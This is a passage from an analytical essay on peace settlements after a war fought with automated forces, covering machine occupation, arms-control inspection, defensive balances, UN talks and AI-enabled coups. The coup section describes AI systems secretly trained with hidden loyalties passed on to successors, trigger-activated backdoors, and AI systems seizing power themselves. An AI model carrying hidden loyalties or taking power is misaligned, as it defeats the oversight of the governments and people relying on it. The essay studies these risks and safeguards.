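People under this kind of surveillance could still refuse to work, sabotage machines, or receive weapons from abroad. They could also try to turn the victor's own citizens against the occupation. France defeated the rebels in Algeria militarily but gave the country independence in 1962, and Portugal did much the same in Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Both governments were losing soldiers in wars that many of their citizens had come to oppose. An occupier that lost only machines would face less pressure at home to withdraw.

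Resistance might therefore survive without being able to end the occupation. A few thousand people could make the occupation miserable by blowing up a power line every month, but it would remain stable if they could not drive the machines out.

### Rule that its subjects cannot end

Dictatorships have needed people to watch and punish other people, and sometimes those people stop doing it. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for 16 million inhabitants, and an even larger number of informants. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The police and soldiers in the city held back, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

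Robots could remove this weakness, unless their designers had made them refuse orders to fire on crowds. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because machines could replace the strikers. A conquered people might then be unable to end foreign rule, however badly they were treated, as long as the victor could maintain its machines.

The victor could still choose to end the occupation. East Germany's rulers lost power in 1989 partly because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save them, as his predecessors had done for other communist governments. A new leader of the victorious state might find an automated occupation too expensive or too shameful to continue. The people living under it would have almost no power to influence that decision, and they might wait generations for it.

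### Why a victor might bind itself

The American political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can gain by limiting its own power. He studied the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. After each war, the strongest state could dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that bound it as well as them. Weaker states that join such institutions get some protection from being dominated or abandoned. The leading state gets their cooperation without having to force them, and rules that may still favour it after its power declines.

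The United States went furthest in this direction after 1945. It helped create the International Monetary Fund and NATO, which gave its allies regular ways to influence its decisions. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more convincing because outsiders can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because their policies usually change slowly.

His argument assumes that the leading state expects to weaken. Suppose a victor will lead for ten years, then be one power among several for another ten. If it dominates the others, it gains 100 a year while it leads but only 20 a year afterwards, because they resent having been dominated, for a total of 1,200. If it accepts limits, it gains 70 a year throughout, or 1,400. But if it expects to lead for all 20 years, dominating is worth 2,000 and accepting limits is still worth 1,400.

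Automation could weaken the case for restraint. A victor that had seized resources its rivals would need later might not expect to decline, and cheap robots would make ruling by force less expensive. Restraint is therefore most attractive to a victor that is unsure how long its lead will last. Most past victors were unsure, but one whose industry doubles every month might not be.

Institutions may not restrain a very powerful state. The political scientist Randall Schweller made this objection in a 2001 review of the book. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the approval of the UN Security Council, which it had helped to design. Several of its closest allies opposed the invasion but could not stop it. Because it ignored them, the United States had to supply most of the troops and money itself. A victor with an automated army would need its allies' troops much less.

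### Promises to a loser without weapons

The bargaining model implies that a victor that would lose only 3 by attacking again cannot credibly promise to leave the loser with 15. Raising the victor's losses from a new attack to 15 would make the promise credible, but signing a treaty would not. The simplest way to raise those losses is to let the loser have some weapons.

The victor would worry that the loser might use any weapons it kept to recover. It could allow only weapons that make an invasion harder and cannot reach the victor's territory, such as coastal defences or short-range interceptors. It could also let the loser join an alliance with other strong states, as West Germany did when it entered NATO. In either case the victor would give up part of what it had won, so the loser would have some reason to believe the victor's promise of peace.

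The victor could also share control of the machines. Three governments, perhaps including the loser's, might each hold a code, with any two codes needed to send the occupation force into a city. This would prevent a sudden attack by that force, but the victor could build another force at home that needed no codes. Rules written into the machines, such as a ban on firing at unarmed people, have a similar weakness, because the victor's engineers could remove them in a software update. To make the promise believable, the victor would have to allow inspection of its factories and software as well as the force in the loser's country.

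### What inspectors would have to count

A peace between two states that both remain armed would also depend on inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count missile silos and submarines, which are large and take years to build. A treaty on automated forces would have to cover ordinary factories too, because a factory run by general-purpose robots might switch from making delivery drones to making attack drones in days. By comparison, American car makers needed months to retool for war after they stopped building civilian cars in February 1942.

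Suppose a treaty lets each side keep 1,000 military machines, and each side has civilian factories that could build 10,000 a month. If one side cheats and the other needs a month to notice and respond, the cheater will have 11,000 machines against 1,000. If the treaty had let each side keep 10,000, the same month of cheating would give the cheater 20,000 against 10,000, an advantage of only 2 to 1. Deep cuts in weapons can therefore make peace less secure when factories can replace the weapons quickly.

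Hidden factories that could build more factories would be worse. A hidden factory that started with 1 percent of the declared industry's capacity and doubled every month would match that industry in less than seven months. After the First World War, a treaty forbade Germany an air force, so Germany secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Inspectors looking for a small hidden factory might likewise have to search other countries, the seabed and perhaps space.

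Software is even harder to inspect. After an inspection, a state could install a new control program that made every machine in its fleet much more effective without changing the number inspectors had counted. A state would also be reluctant to show inspectors a program whose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail because the openness needed to prove that a state is complying may also help its rival attack.

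Some proposals would limit the development of advanced AI instead of inspecting weapons software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes the broadly similar Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead.

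War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how inspectors might verify limits on the use of AI chips. A jointly run secretariat would receive authenticated records of the chips' activity and compare them with lists of how many chips each side had. If the records and lists didn't match, the secretariat could ask for a controlled visit. Both sides would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The article warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

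Limits on large AI systems would only partly control automated weapons. Russia's V2U attack drone ran on a commercially available processor, and a state could improve the software for such a drone without the enormous data centres that would be monitored under these agreements. The limits would be more useful against a sudden leap in general AI, which could give one side better weapons designs and strategy at the same time.

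### Forces built only to defend

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could make a stable balance possible. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he proposes that rivals build defensive systems on a huge scale while verifying strict limits on offensive weapons. Defensive weapons would not have to be better than offensive ones, because there could be far more of them. Drexler therefore considers the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading.

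His idea works well in theory for the treaty with 1,000 machines on each side. Suppose each side also has 10,000 interceptors that cannot leave its own territory. A side that cheated for a month would have 11,000 machines able to attack, but the other side would have the same number able to defend. The defender would have gained a month to build more weapons, complain publicly or find allies.

Drexler builds on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that states are safest when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet because defensive weapons can also support an attack. In October 1973, Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles to protect its army as soldiers crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli forces. Interceptors that can shoot down nearly every missile also weaken a nuclear-armed rival's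 ability to retaliate, so the rival might see them as preparation for an attack.

Inspectors would therefore have to check each weapon's capabilities, such as its range and whether its owner could move it, without learning how to defeat it. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler proposes doing this through "structured transparency", which would let each side confirm the other's capabilities and limits without seeing sensitive details. He expects AI to help design such systems, but he doesn't set out a working design for the weapons or the inspections.

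In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler uses illustrative figures to explain the incentives. Each side gets 95 if both choose defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, either could end up at 100 or −100. A side that cheats while the other chooses defence therefore gains only 5. If detected cheating led to an arms race with an average value of zero, a one-in-twenty chance of detection would cancel that gain.

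The result depends heavily on these numbers. Drexler bases them on the expectation that both sides would have enormous material wealth, and admits that he may be undervaluing the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If a government valued defence at 60 and victory at 100, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than 40 percent of the time.

Drexler also thinks governments may reject the cooperative option because they don't believe it is possible, their armed forces have always planned to win, or they expect the other side to cheat. A state that understood the benefits of cooperation could press its rival to accept them by pointing out the dangers of continuing the race, which he considers more believable and less provocative than threatening punishment. This might work before a war or during a stalemate, but a state that has already won would need a different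 reason to give up any of its gains.

### The UN talks

Actual negotiations are much less ambitious. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to support a call for negotiations.

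The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, criticised the delay.

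The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would not limit the number of machines built to fight other machines, so it could not create a military balance. It would matter more after a victory, because machines that could not target people would be of little use for a massacre. However, a victor that nobody could punish could ignore the treaty. Some of the states most likely to own large automated forces also opposed binding rules.

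### Who commands the machines

A settlement can also fail because someone seizes power in the winning state. In April 1961, four French generals took control of Algiers to stop their government from giving up Algeria. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops over radio and television, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Generals commanding an army of machines would not have needed the conscripts' cooperation.

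Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) concludes that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy, and that the people most likely to do so are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The analysis concerns AI systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

AI systems could help one person or a small group seize power in three ways. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. Someone could secretly design AI systems to serve him while they appeared to serve the state, and those systems could build the same hidden loyalty into their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or take over military robots that others had already deployed. Researchers have shown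 that an AI system can hide a trained behaviour until a particular signal activates it, but nobody has shown a hidden loyalty surviving several generations of military systems.

Victory would make a coup more tempting, because the winner would control a large automated army, perhaps spread over a conquered country and operating under emergency powers left from the war. Whoever seized power would also inherit the peace settlement, and could quickly break promises of good treatment to the losers that the previous government might have kept for years.

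Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and protect them from tampering, even by senior executives. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, make sure that no one person commands enough machines to seize power, and avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project.

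Using several suppliers helps only if the loyal suppliers' machines would oppose a disloyal supplier's. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of secretly controlling its own machines. With one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that it secretly controls the entire army. With five, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 23 percent, but the chance that three or more are is only about 0.1 percent. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. If one of the five suppliers were disloyal, the other four suppliers' machines would therefore need clear instructions to stop its machines, and those instructions could start a battle by mistake.

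One reader of the post objected that politicians might use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another worried that hackers could impersonate a trusted leader, however carefully a country chose the few people in command. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to taking power. It still thinks the safeguards would help, because some would be outside any one person's control and leaders may attempt a coup only when they see an easy chance.

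One reader objected that preventing coups might do harm by leaving more time for AI systems to seize power for themselves, if that would be much worse than rule by a human dictator. Others replied that someone planning a coup would have to trust AI systems with enormous power while most people opposed him, which would also make it easy for those systems to take over. Some safeguards, such as checking for hidden loyalties, would reduce both dangers, but others might reduce one and increase the other, so each needs to be assessed separately.

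For a defeated country, the most relevant objection is that all these safeguards protect only people inside the victor's political system. Another reader pointed out that even without a coup, a government that controlled overwhelming AI would not represent anyone abroad. A perfectly democratic victor could vote to keep an occupied people under guard forever. To protect them, the victor's constitution would have to give outsiders rights that voters could not easily remove.

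### Victors who fall out and outsiders who rearm

Allies that win together may soon fight over what they have won. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro defeated the Ottoman Empire in the First Balkan War and signed a peace treaty in May 1913. Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece a month later because it wanted a larger share of Macedonia. It lost, and the Ottomans used the war to retake Edirne.

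Automated war might encourage this kind of betrayal. Suppose two allies start with 1,000 machines each. One does most of the fighting and finishes with 600, while the other holds back and finishes with 950. Under Lanchester's square law, the second could destroy the first and have 737 machines left. Both allies can foresee this, so each has a reason to let the other do the fighting, or to start preparing for the next war before this one ends. They could reduce the danger by agreeing early how to divide territory and factories, though the weaker ally would still need a way to enforce the agreement.

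Rivalry between victors would probably help the losers less than it helped Germany and Japan after 1945, because machines would make the losers' support worth less.

States that stayed out of the war would have seen a country lose everything because its machines were slightly worse, which would give them a strong reason to arm. Even with weaker forces, they could deter the victor if they were able to do it more harm than conquering them was worth. Those with nuclear industries might build second-strike forces. On Ikenberry's argument, the victor could calm them by showing restraint, but they could not be sure that its next government would do the same.

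The most dangerous period might therefore come soon after the victory, while other states were arming but not yet safe. The victor could attack them before they finished, and each conquest would frighten the rest more. If it waited, several well-armed states could settle into a standoff much like the present nuclear one. Peace between those states might be stable, but the victor's machines would still control the people it had already conquered.
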